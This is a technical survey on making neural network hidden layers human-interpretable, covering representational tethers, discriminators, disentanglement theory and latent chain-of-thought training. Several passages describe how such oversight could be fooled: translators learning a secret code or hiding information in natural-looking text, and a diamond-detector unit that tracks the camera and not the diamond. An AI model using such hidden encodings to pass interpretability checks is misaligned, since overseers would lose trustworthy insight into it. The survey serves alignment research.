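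Kaj_Sotala proposed training an AI system to make predictions as usual, while also requiring that a classifier trained on human brain activity correctly identify the concepts in the system's hidden layers. A milder version would only measure how similar the two sets of activations are, by testing whether a map between them takes a person's brain activity for "cat" to the AI system's representation of a cat.

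Unlike a discriminator, this classifier learns to distinguish cats from dogs rather than human activity from artificial activity, and it does not keep learning as the AI system changes. The system could therefore produce activations that the classifier labels correctly but that resemble nothing in a human brain. A discriminator that also compared the activations with human recordings would make this harder, but would need far more brain data. The classifier also takes brain scans as input, so using it would require converting the AI system's activations into that format, and a flexible enough conversion could create the similarity that the classifier is supposed to test.

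### Representational tethers

Representational tethers are a more detailed proposal for linking an AI system's hidden layer to human thought. One network translates the activations at a narrow layer into a human format, which could be written language or patterns of brain activity. A second network translates the result back into activations.

The training uses two losses, named after terms from the study of translation. The adequacy loss preserves meaning by penalizing the distance between the original activations and those reconstructed from the intermediate version. The fluency loss trains the intermediate version to resemble real human data. These correspond to the reconstruction and adversarial losses in Wang and Lee's summary system, but here the gradients also reach the AI system itself, so it learns to use concepts that are easy to translate.

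Training on either loss alone can produce a useless translator. If the translator only had to preserve information, it could pick two patterns of brain activity to stand for 0 and 1 and write out the activations in binary, though no human brain produces such a sequence. If it only had to fool the discriminator, it could produce natural thoughts unrelated to the activations. The more the AI system's concepts differ from human ones, the more the translator has to sacrifice either information or naturalness.

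A tether could also replace the original activations with the ones that come back from translation. Training on the main task would then directly favor translatable concepts, because the rest of the network could not use any information lost in translation.

The main objection is that the two translators could learn a secret code. For example, the first might write "blue" whenever the activations represent red, and the second might reverse the swap. Reconstruction would be perfect and most of the sentences would sound natural, but they would mislead a person reading them.

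One reply is that a consistent swap is hard to hide. People associate red flowers with romance more than blue ones, so text that swapped the two colours would slightly break the patterns of ordinary writing. A code that fitted every such pattern would be nearly a correct translation. Mini-vec2vec and the "fnord" experiment give this reply some support, since in both, relationships alone were enough to identify the right match.

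Even without swapping any meanings, a translator could, like CycleGAN's networks, hide extra information in text that seemed natural and even accurate. A small set of matched examples, with activations and text known to represent the same situation, would help prevent swaps but would not rule out hidden information.

Written language is a more realistic choice than brain recordings, which are scarce, but it captures less of what people think. One second of the AI system's activity might take an hour to read or be as hard to follow as an advanced textbook in an unfamiliar field.

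### Learning from human judgements of similarity

Google DeepMind and its collaborators have made image networks more human-like without brain recordings or a discriminator. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people choose the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most image networks choose the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

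Psychologists had already collected millions of these choices, but they covered only a few thousand images. Networks trained directly on them overfitted and forgot much of what they knew. The researchers therefore used three steps:

1. They froze a large pretrained image network and trained a small linear layer on top of it to predict the human choices. This became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher to judge millions of new triplets, drawn from about a million images. Two images in each triplet came from one cluster and the third from another.
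3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

For each triplet, the teacher's three pairwise similarities become three probabilities that add up to one, and so do the student's. The student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.8 to fox and cat, 0.1 to fox and starfish, and 0.1 to cat and starfish, while the student gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is

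0.8 log(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.55

so the student moves its representations of the fox and the cat closer together. As Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same title, explain, a further penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values, to preserve the finer distinctions that it has already learned.

This is supervised learning of the relationships between representations instead of the activations themselves. Rotating all of a student network's representations would leave the similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so people don't have to specify what any unit should contain. Their judgements do constrain which input gets which representation, because each one is about three particular images, whereas a discriminator leaves this open.

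To test the students, the researchers collected new human choices at three levels of difficulty. The table shows how often the networks chose the same image as most people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
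| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The largest improvements were for broad categories. Before training, one network represented lizards as similar to plants with the same colours and textures, but after training it placed them near other animals. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like, and they tended to be less certain about triplets that took people longer to decide.

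The new representations were also generally more useful. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Every network also did better on photographs that image networks tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of this improvement may come from the large network inside the teacher rather than from the human choices. Even so, the results are encouraging evidence on Sucholutsky and colleagues' question of whether more human-like representations lead to more human-like behaviour.

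### Whether the reference limits the learner

A learner can outperform its reference even if training with a discriminator makes the distribution of its activations match the reference's perfectly. Suppose a reference network sorts 100 photographs into 50 dogs and 50 cats, but labels ten of the dogs as cats and ten of the cats as dogs. A learner that corrects all 20 mistakes still represents 50 dogs and 50 cats. The two populations of activations can therefore be identical, in which case the discriminator cannot distinguish them.

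The adversarial loss discourages a learner from making distinctions that the reference network doesn't make. If the reference network represents wolves and dogs in the same way, a learner that separates them produces activations that never occur among the reference samples. The discriminator learns to recognise these activations, and the adversarial loss pushes the learner to merge the two animals again. A borrowed reference therefore limits the kinds of state a layer can have more than it limits how accurately the layer uses them. A strong enough task loss can still outweigh the adversarial loss. The smaller model trained with GANPO scored 48.7% on a mathematics test, compared with 46.3% before preference training, although DPO alone accounted for most of that gain.

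Human references have a similar effect. In two of the three tests, the networks trained by Muttenthaler and colleagues matched the majority's choice more often than a typical person did. Individual mistakes partly cancel out when many people answer, so a network that learns from all of them can be more consistent than any one of them. Learning from many people does not help with mistakes that most of them share, such as taking a convincing plastic tree for a real one.

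The limit matters most where human concepts fit the task poorly. In the discussion of the 2015 proposal, Kaj_Sotala expected the brain to represent some things, such as abstract mathematics, inefficiently because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared it for them. An AI system that had to keep its mathematical ideas close to human ones might be easier to oversee but worse at mathematics. Tethers would make this restriction explicit, since the rest of the network could not use any thought that was lost in translation into human terms. Developers competing to make new discoveries would therefore have a strong reason to remove the tethers.

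## What a fooled discriminator does not prove

A network that fools a discriminator may still have the wrong representation, for two reasons. Many representations share the same distribution, so even a perfect discriminator cannot tell them apart. A real discriminator also has a limited number of weights and training samples, so it may not detect when the distributions differ.

### Size and hue, rotated by 45 degrees

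Suppose a designer wants a two-unit code for pictures of a coloured ball. One unit should hold the ball's size, s, and the other its hue, c. Both are independent and follow a standard Gaussian, so the reference samples are pairs of independent Gaussian numbers. A network could learn the intended code (s, c), or it could learn

u = (s + c)/√2
v = (c − s)/√2

which is the same code rotated by 45 degrees. The variance of u is (1 + 1)/2, or 1, and so is the variance of v. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2, or 0. The rotated code therefore also consists of independent standard Gaussians. The density of a Gaussian pair depends only on its distance from the centre, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The best possible discriminator outputs one half everywhere for both codes, and its gradient is zero.

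The rotated code contains all the information, but neither unit represents size or hue alone. Raising u by 1 while holding v fixed raises size and hue by 0.71 each, so the ball grows and changes colour. *DSReg* gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one unit mixes the positions of the two objects, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

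### Two meanings for a unit that is on 30% of the time

In the earlier diamond vault example, a camera could show a diamond that was not there. Suppose the designers know that the diamond is in the vault 30% of the time, and they train a unit to be 1 when the diamond is present. Their discriminator compares the unit's values with random samples that are 1 with probability 0.3. The table shows what was actually true in 1,000 recordings.

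| | Camera shows a diamond | Camera shows no diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 280 | 20 |
| Diamond absent | 20 | 680 |

A thief has left a fake diamond in 20 of the recordings, and something blocks the camera's view of the real diamond in another 20. A unit that encodes whether the diamond is present equals 1 for 300 of the recordings, and so does a unit that encodes whether the camera shows a diamond. The second unit is wrong about whether the diamond is present in 40 recordings, including all 20 with a fake, but the discriminator cannot distinguish it from the first.

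Training can make the errors balance. If there were 30 fakes instead of 20, the camera unit would output 1 for 310 recordings, and a perfect discriminator would eventually detect the excess. The network could then remove it by switching the unit off for any ten of those recordings, such as the ten darkest. A unit could even output 1 for 300 recordings that all lack the diamond. It would be wrong 600 times and still match the reference frequency.

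Showing the discriminator the footage as well would help only if its reference samples paired footage with the truth about the diamond. The designers do not have such pairs for the recordings that would fool them.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem with the rotated code also arises for distributions other than the Gaussian. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that every set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many scrambled versions with exactly the same distribution. In each version, changing any one of the original factors changes every unit. The scrambling is reversible, so it loses no information.

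The proof builds the scrambled version in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, written as a fraction. Each factor is now spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each fraction with the value that has the same percentile in a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the resulting list by a rotation or reflection matrix that contains no zeros, so that every output depends on every input. The list is still Gaussian.
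4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

For example, suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have values of 0.84 and 0.50. Step 2 turns them into 1 and 0. The 45-degree rotation gives 0.71 and −0.71, and the last step turns these into 0.76 and 0.24. If the first factor had been 0.50 instead, both results would have been 0.50, so changing one factor changes both units. Step 2 converts the factors to Gaussian values because the rotation leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged, whereas it would alter the even one.

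Two worlds could produce identical pictures even if the true factors were size and hue in one and the scrambled pair in the other. A method that learns only from the pictures must produce the same representation in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that this result holds even with infinite data, so more pictures would not help.

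A discriminator that receives images and codes together, as BiGAN's does, can't detect the scrambling either. Let f be the scrambling function, and suppose the pairs (x, E(x)) and (G(z), z) already match. If the encoder applies f to its codes and the generator applies f⁻¹ to z before generating each image, the codes in both kinds of pair change in the same way, so the pairs still match.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but the true factors may be easier to learn from real data. Locatello and colleagues point out that real-world images have structure, and that a network's architecture may happen to favour the true factors. They call such preferences inductive biases and conclude that learning the true factors requires them in both the network and the data. Experiments are needed to test whether the usual methods have suitable biases.

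### An experiment with 12,600 networks

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods for learning separate factors, including FactorVAE, which uses a discriminator. They ran each method on seven image datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 networks. The true factors were known for every dataset, so the researchers could score each network on six measures of how well its units separated those factors.

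The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

This would matter less if people could recognise the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues tried to identify them from quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the estimated dependence between units, but found no clear pattern. They also chose the method and penalty strength that scored best in one set of runs, and compared a network trained with those settings to a randomly chosen network. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well.

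| Where the settings came from | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Good settings therefore carried over to new random seeds, but hardly at all to new datasets. A designer with unlabelled data faces the situation in the right-hand column, and would do only slightly better than by choosing settings at random.

The encoders in this experiment map each image to a distribution of possible codes. Training applies most of the penalties to a random code from that distribution, but people normally use its mean as the representation. As the penalties grew stronger, the dimensions of the random codes generally became less dependent on each other, while the dimensions of the means became more dependent. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlations between the dimensions of the means. A discriminator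 such as FactorVAE's can therefore give an accurate result for the codes it receives even as the codes people use become more dependent.

Higher scores did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task either. But few of the networks separated the factors well, which weakens this evidence against separating them.

### Extra information about the factors

Several kinds of extra information can rule out the scrambled representations. One is an auxiliary variable, which is observed alongside each input and affects the factors, such as the time or place of a recording. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) traces the central result to Hyvärinen and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that the factors can be identified using such a variable if they are independent once its value is known and their distributions change enough with it.

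To see why this works, suppose the ball pictures come from two shops. In the first, size and hue both have a variance of 1, which hides the rotation. In the second, the variance of size is 4 while that of hue is still 1. There, u and v each have a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.6. A discriminator that tested for independence within each shop would therefore reject the rotated code. If the variance of hue had also risen to 4, the correlation would be zero and the second shop would not help.

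*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) studies a version in which each signal has its own auxiliary variable, and the other signals and their variables don't help predict that signal. These theorems often give little guidance on how much data is enough. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that two leading results on auxiliary variables hold only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

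Interventions also provide information. If someone photographs balls of many sizes but only one hue, the rotated code becomes (s/√2, −s/√2), so all the codes lie on one diagonal line. The direction of that line represents size.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that this takes far fewer experiments than one per factor if each experiment fixes several factors at once. For any two factors, one experiment must fix the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six experiments are enough for 20 factors, because there are 20 ways to choose three experiments out of six. If each factor is fixed in a different set of three, the condition holds, since no set of three contains another. In general, the number of experiments needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

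The experimenter does not need to know which factors each experiment fixed. The method recovers this along with the factors, leaving only their order and scale undetermined. Lee and colleagues also bound the error when data are limited. But they assume that the data are a linear mixture of the factors, which is not true of photographs. They also need data with no intervention, recorded at two noise levels whose ratio differs from factor to factor.

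Labels are the most direct remedy, and sometimes very few are enough. If the code for the balls is correct except for an unknown rotation or reflection, two accurately labelled balls determine it, as long as their positions in the code are not on one line through the centre. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that very few labels could identify the good runs among networks trained without labels. Using the labels during training worked better, and both approaches still worked with imprecise labels and with labels for only some factors. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) gives a linear method for matching learned units to human concepts, with a guarantee for limited data.

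A few labels would not necessarily fix the diamond detector. The two candidate meanings agree in 960 of the 1,000 recordings, so labels from those recordings cannot distinguish between them. The designers would need correct labels for some of the other 40, but they could not reliably label a recording of a trick that nobody had thought of.

### Limits on how the factors can mix

The scrambling function in the impossibility theorem is usually nonlinear, so limiting the network to linear functions can exclude it. Suppose the balls' sizes and hues are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the reference codes fill a square. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees stands the square on one corner. The code for a ball with a size and hue of 1 moves to (1.41, 0), which is outside the reference square, so a discriminator can easily detect the rotation. The four-step construction maps the square onto itself,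 but a linear network cannot compute it.

This is the basis of independent component analysis, a classical technique for separating mixed signals. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026), if the data are a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian factors, and there are at least as many measurements as factors, the data determine the factors up to their order, scale, sign and offset. Gaussian factors are the exception because rotating them does not change their distribution.

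Deep networks are not linear, so they need some other restriction. LeJEPA's comes from pairs of views of the same thing. Klindt and colleagues show why this matters with a function that rotates each point around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. A point at distance 0.5 turns by 90 degrees and a point at distance 1 by 180 degrees, which winds the code into a spiral. The result is still exactly Gaussian, so it passes a test of the distribution alone. But the rotation can move two nearby views far apart, so LeJEPA's prediction loss penalises it.

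The guarantee depends heavily on how the data are generated. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on pictures of a simulated two-jointed arm. A linear map from the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the code when they drew the angles from a Gaussian, but never more than 50% when the pictures came from an arm carrying out a task. The task data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

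The chosen distribution can also have the wrong shape. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) points out that many factors, such as directions and joint angles, lie on circles or curved surfaces, and that a target with a different shape can force the network to distort them. Hue, for example, runs around a wheel. A single Gaussian unit would have to cut the wheel somewhere and place two nearly identical hues at opposite ends of its range.

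LeJEPA still leaves an unknown rotation. *DSReg* uses the way the factors affect the data to find it. Suppose size affects measurements A and B, while hue affects B and C. There are then four connections between units and measurements. In the rotated code, each unit affects all three measurements, so there are six connections. Choosing the rotation with the fewest connections therefore recovers size and hue, apart from their order and signs.

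*DSReg* proves that this works if no two factors affect exactly the same set of measurements and their effects do not cancel out. One factor's set may contain another's, as when lighting affects every pixel and an object's position affects only some. In practice, the method minimises a smoother quantity than the number of connections. On encoders trained on rendered pictures, it did as well as a rotation fitted using the true factors. When two factors had identical sets, it separated the pair from the other factors but not the two from each other, as the theory predicts. All these tests used simulated or rendered data.

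*SplitJEPA* (2026) aims only to separate the factors that stay the same between views from those that vary. The leftover rotation can mix these two groups too, and separating them requires sufficiently diverse pairs of views.

### An encoder that extracts only noise

All the examples so far would fool a perfect discriminator. A discriminator of limited size can also accept codes unrelated to the content of the data. In *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017) proved this for BiGAN, whose discriminator compares pairs of real images and their codes with pairs of generated images and the codes that produced them.

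They start by adding a little noise to the real images. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels and each code has 100 numbers. Replacing every hundredth pixel with Gaussian noise makes little visible difference, but leaves exactly 100 noisy pixels. The encoder and generator then work as follows:

- **The encoder** copies the 100 noisy pixels and ignores the other 9,900. Its codes follow the Gaussian prior perfectly, and they say nothing about what the picture shows.
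- **The generator** stores a list of m real images and divides the space of codes into m equally likely regions, one for each image. Given a code, it looks up the image for that region and writes the code into the noisy pixels.

In both kinds of pair, the discriminator receives a realistic image whose noisy pixels match its code. The only difference is that the generator takes its images from a fixed list and always pairs a given code with the same image. A perfect discriminator would detect this, so the result does not contradict the earlier proof that a perfectly trained encoder and generator invert each other. A smaller discriminator cannot detect it if the list is long enough.

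The theorem makes "long enough" precise. For any ε above zero, there is such a generator for which every discriminator with fewer than p weights satisfies

|avg φ(D(x, E(x))) − avg φ(D(G(z), z))| ≤ ε

where φ is the function that the training objective applies to the discriminator's output, such as a logarithm. The list needs

m = pΔ² log²(pΔLL_φ/ε)/ε²

images. Here Δ limits the size of φ, L_φ limits its steepness, and L limits how quickly the discriminator's output changes with its weights. The proof chooses the stored images at random and shows that, for any one discriminator, the two averages are very likely to be close. It then extends this to all discriminators of the given size at once, by checking a finite set of them that lies close to all the others.

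The generator in the proof is far too large to build. If the discriminator has p = 1 million weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² alone comes to 100 million images, and storing that many images of 10,000 pixels would take about a trillion weights. The encoder needs only 100 weights. An ordinary image generator that copied its code into the noisy pixels could presumably replace the one in the proof, as long as the discriminator could not detect how the rest of the picture depended on the code.

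The proof also relies on the added noise. Arora and colleagues say the proof extends to ordinary images if a small network can extract some random bits from them, but they preferred not to assume that it can.

They blame the networks' flexibility, which lets them behave in ways the designer did not expect, and the fact that training never calculates the probability of the data. Calculating it would expose a generator that left most of the data out. They leave open whether training would ever find these bad solutions. The evidence suggests that training usually does not find them for the encoder, since BiGAN's features were much better than an autoencoder's at recognising objects, and pure noise would have been useless.

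Arora and colleagues describe an earlier test that also found problems with the generator. It relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a fairly small group of people is likely to include two with the same birthday. If a generator can produce only N different images, duplicates start to appear after about √N samples. The testers therefore draw a batch, have a computer find the most similar images and check these by eye. Duplicates in a batch of 500 would suggest that the generator makes no more than about 250,000 different images. The testers found such limits in trained GANs, including one with the same design as BiGAN, though that one did slightly better than the others.

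### BigGAN's discriminator and unseen images

A discriminator may also memorize its reference samples instead of learning what they have in common. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested this on BigGAN, the image generator on which BigBiGAN was later based. Its discriminator classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of real photographs it had not seen.

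Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator had memorised the training set. They did not consider this a fault, because they see the discriminator's role as distilling the training data into a useful signal for the generator, not as generalising. The generator did not seem to have memorised anything, because its images visibly differed from the closest training photographs and it could blend smoothly from one image to another.

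*GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, a post about this result, asks why the second figure was not close to zero. A discriminator that had learned what real photographs look like should accept nearly all the unseen ones, and one that accepted only the photographs it had memorised should reject nearly all of them, but BigGAN's did neither. The post's author came to think that the discriminator behaves more or less arbitrarily on anything unlike the two sets of images it trained on, and that arbitrary answers are right about half the time.

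Another participant guessed at how such a discriminator could train a good generator. In this explanation, the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training photograph. The generator's images keep moving toward the photographs, and the discriminator keeps pushing them away. Because the images keep moving through the space between photographs, the generator learns to make new images without ever copying a photograph. Nobody in the discussion had tested this explanation.

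Some evidence does not fit simple memorisation. Using a smaller discriminator made training worse, as did dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both should have helped if memorising were the main problem. BigGAN also trained much more stably on a collection of 292 million images. At the batch size used, 500,000 training steps would cover that collection only about three and a half times, leaving little opportunity to memorise individual images. A test on unseen images from this collection might have settled whether the discriminator was memorising, but Brock and colleagues did not report one.

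Whichever explanation is right, the score from BigGAN's discriminator did not measure realism, since the discriminator rejected nearly half of the real photographs it had not seen. In another experiment that supports this, Brock and colleagues froze the discriminator partway through training and kept training the generator. The generator collapsed at once, ruining its images, yet it fooled the discriminator more completely than ever. The discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300.

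For hidden layers, the risk of memorisation depends on where the reference samples come from. A Gaussian prior can supply new samples at every step, so there is no fixed set to memorise. A collection of headlines or recorded body poses is limited, so it makes sense to keep some samples out of training and check whether the discriminator accepts them too. Even if it does, the network may have found another way to fool the discriminator, as in the earlier experiments where new classifiers recovered information that the discriminator had missed.

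### Structures that a network need not use as intended

Designers often give part of a network a name, such as "pose" or "summary", and use a discriminator to give its contents the right form. But training selects whatever contents lower the loss, which does not depend on the name.

A thought experiment shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a designer wants a model of the world that people can read. The designer writes a program that simulates chemistry atom by atom and keeps it fixed. The designer then runs a search for a starting arrangement of atoms, and for rules that convert the simulation's state into predictions, so that the predictions match what people have observed. Since the designer wrote the simulation, it should be easy to find, for example, a diamond in it.

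However, a simulation of chemistry can contain a computer made of simulated atoms. The search might therefore find a starting arrangement that builds such a computer and uses it to run a completely different, more efficient model of the world. The conversion rules would read the computer's output. The predictions would be excellent and every atom would obey the laws of chemistry, but there would be no diamond to find. This is more likely than it sounds, because far more arrangements make good predictions in unintended ways than in the intended one.

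A discriminator might not help. Even if it required the arrangement of atoms to look natural, a search with enough freedom might find a computer that also looked natural, much as CycleGAN's networks encoded photographs in ordinary-looking maps. In general, a network trained to pass a detector of its internal properties may do so without gaining the property the designer wanted.

One reply is that the designer can look for concepts in the information that different models share. Many models would predict the same observations, and a concept such as "diamond" may correspond to information that most of them contain, even if it has no fixed place in any one of them. This narrows the search, but the designer still needs a way to recognise the shared information.

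A stronger reply is that some structures force a network to behave in a certain way. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears. Training cannot change this, because the layer cannot represent any other kind of function. The fixed body model in the pose system imposes a similar limit.

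These limits work because the designers knew what it means to shift an image or bend a knee, so they could state the property they wanted as a rule about the network's calculations. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule for "the diamond is present" that would exclude "the camera shows a diamond".

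## Judging a layer by what can be decoded from it

A designer who can't say what a layer's activations should be may still recognise a good image or sentence decoded from them. Some methods therefore train the layer through its decoded output instead of setting targets for the activations.

### Blending two codes

Ordinary training teaches an autoencoder to reconstruct images individually, so it does not determine what the decoder should produce from a code halfway between two images' codes. If the images show lines and the code has captured their angles, the halfway code should decode to a line at the halfway angle. If the autoencoder has only memorised its training images, the result may be two faint lines on top of each other.

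Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, used these blends for training. Their method, the adversarially constrained autoencoder, or ACAI, mixes the codes of two images, αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, and decodes the mixture. A critic receives only the decoded image and guesses α, which lies between 0 (no blending) and 0.5 (an equal blend). The critic minimises

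(d(x̂_α) − α)² + d(γx + (1 − γ)x̂)²

where d is its guess, x̂_α is the decoded blend, x is a real image, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and γ is 0.2. The second term teaches the critic to answer 0 for images that do not combine two sources. The autoencoder minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ d(x̂_α)²

with λ = 0.5, so it learns to make the critic answer 0 for blends too. If the critic correctly guesses 0.4 for a blend, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.08. If the blend looks more natural and the critic guesses 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.005. The gradient passes through the decoder into the encoder, which learns to arrange its codes so that the points between them also decode to realistic images. Nobody has to supply the image that a blend should produce.

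Berthelot and colleagues measured the quality of blends using small pictures of a single line, which differed only in the line's angle. They checked whether each blend looked like a real line and whether the angle changed evenly from the first picture to the last. ACAI did best on both measures among seven autoencoders. A variational autoencoder produced realistic lines, but their angles changed erratically. An adversarial autoencoder changed the angle smoothly, but its lines deteriorated midway through the sequence, even though its discriminator had matched the codes to a Gaussian.

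They then tested the codes on photographs and handwritten digits. They trained a single-layer classifier on the codes. For clustering, they sorted the codes into ten groups without labels and matched the groups to the digits as well as possible. Each code contained 1,024 numbers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 256 for the other datasets.

| Test | Plain autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | ACAI | Best of the others |
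|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying MNIST digits | 93.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Classifying photographed house numbers | 22.7% | 22.8% | 85.1% | 77.9% |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 42.9% | 64.0% | 60.7% |
| Clustering MNIST digits | 53.7% | 81.0% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Clustering house numbers | 15.6% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 31.5% |

These are large improvements over the plain autoencoder, though some depend on the size of the code. With a 32-number code, accuracy on house numbers rose only from 26.2% to 34.5%.

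Berthelot and colleagues suggest that good blending and useful codes may be linked, but their results include an exception. The 77.9% in the table comes from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images from noisy copies, but on the line test its blends often just faded one picture into the other.

### What the critic leaves out

ACAI's critic scores each blend in isolation, so any realistic image could fool it, including a copy of one of the two originals. ACAI's blends usually changed smoothly, but the loss does not require this.

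Beißwenger, Dihlmann and Lensch (2026), in *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images*, address this problem in a modern image generator. The generator produces codes, which an autoencoder's decoder turns into pictures. Generated codes tend to lie between those of training images, so the decoder has to handle blends well. Their discriminator compares the decoded blend with one of its two source images and learns to pick out the real one. A second loss keeps the blend at the right distance from each source:

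(d_A/(d_A + d_B) − α)²

Here α is how far the blended code lies from A towards B, and d_A and d_B are the decoded blend's distances from the reconstructions of A and B. If α is 0.25 and the decoder copies A, d_A is zero and the loss is 0.0625, although the discriminator loss alone would allow the copy. If the decoder fades the two pictures together, this loss can be zero, but the discriminator loss penalises the unnatural result.

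The method, InterpTok, improved the generator's FID from 11.61 to 8.48. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The discriminator accounts for only part of this improvement, because InterpTok also aligns its codes with the features of a pretrained vision network. Without such alignment losses, the codes were harder for the generator to learn.

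### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In latent chain of thought, the model instead feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, repeats this several times, and then writes the answer. This is faster because existing methods typically use only about ten of these vectors, as *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. A vector may also hold more information than a word does. One word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a hidden state in the small language model GPT-2 has 768 numbers.

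Nobody can observe what the right vectors would be. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a damaged latent state may not be noticeable until it causes a later reasoning error. The model can still read the question, so its output may look plausible even when the latent state has lost part of the problem.

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training these states. They used about 386,000 school mathematics problems with written solutions, and a GPT-2 model that had already learned to solve such problems in writing. The table gives the model's best accuracy after each kind of further training.

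| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 43.1% |
| No steps, answer only | 18.7% |
| Latent steps, trained on the answer only (two versions) | 9.8% and 18.3% |
| Latent steps introduced in stages | 31.2% |
| In stages, with states pulled towards fixed embeddings | 23.2% |
| In stages, with the text of each step recoverable | 34.9% |
| The same, with two vectors per step | 39.1% |

Training on the final answer alone did no better than using no reasoning steps. To find out why, Chen and colleagues measured the gradient that reached each of the six latent vectors. Most of it reached the first. The error on held-out problems fell early in training and then rose. The vectors also drifted away from the region occupied by embeddings of written steps. Chen and colleagues think the weak gradients caused the drift, which is plausible, but they did not test the two separately.

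The result was similar with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. It scored 33.8% with latent steps trained only on the answer, 33.0% with no steps, and 60.2% with written steps. On a set of logic puzzles, the score was 78.6% with or without latent steps.

Introducing latent steps in stages worked much better. The model first replaces one written step with a vector and learns to write the remaining steps and the answer. It then replaces another step after every three passes through the data. At first, each new vector has to help predict the next step, which gives it a strong and specific gradient. At the start of each stage, Chen and colleagues also had to reset the optimiser, which keeps a running record of past gradients. Without the reset, accuracy fell from 31.2% to 24.7%. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning with staged training outperformed written steps, reaching 97.4%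 compared with 80.8%.

### Fixed embeddings and recoverable text

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of tying each latent state to the written step it replaces. The first sets a target among the activations. If L_t is the latent state for step t, and e_t is the average of the embeddings of that step's words, it adds the loss

‖L_t − e_t‖²

The second judges only what can be decoded. A second copy of GPT-2, D, reads the latent state and has to write out the step's text, S_t. The added loss is

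−log D(S_t | L_t)

and its gradient trains both the decoder and the latent state. The state can take any form from which the decoder can recover the text.

The first method lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.2%, while the second raised it to 34.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to information lost in the fixed targets. An average ignores word order, so "6 − 2" and "2 − 6" have the same average embedding. But when they gave a model the correct averages and trained it to answer from those alone, it scored 41.2%, close to the 43.1% for written steps, so the averages kept most of what the model needed. They also suggest that the model could not produce the averages accurately enough, which was probably the larger problem.

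Later results also suggest that fixed targets can work if designers choose them well. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) converts each latent state into word probabilities and trains them to match a weighted mixture of the words in a step. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, scaled to add up to one, the 6 in "6 − 2" gets 0.37 and the 2 gets 0.30. In "2 − 6" these two weights are swapped, so the mixture preserves the order.

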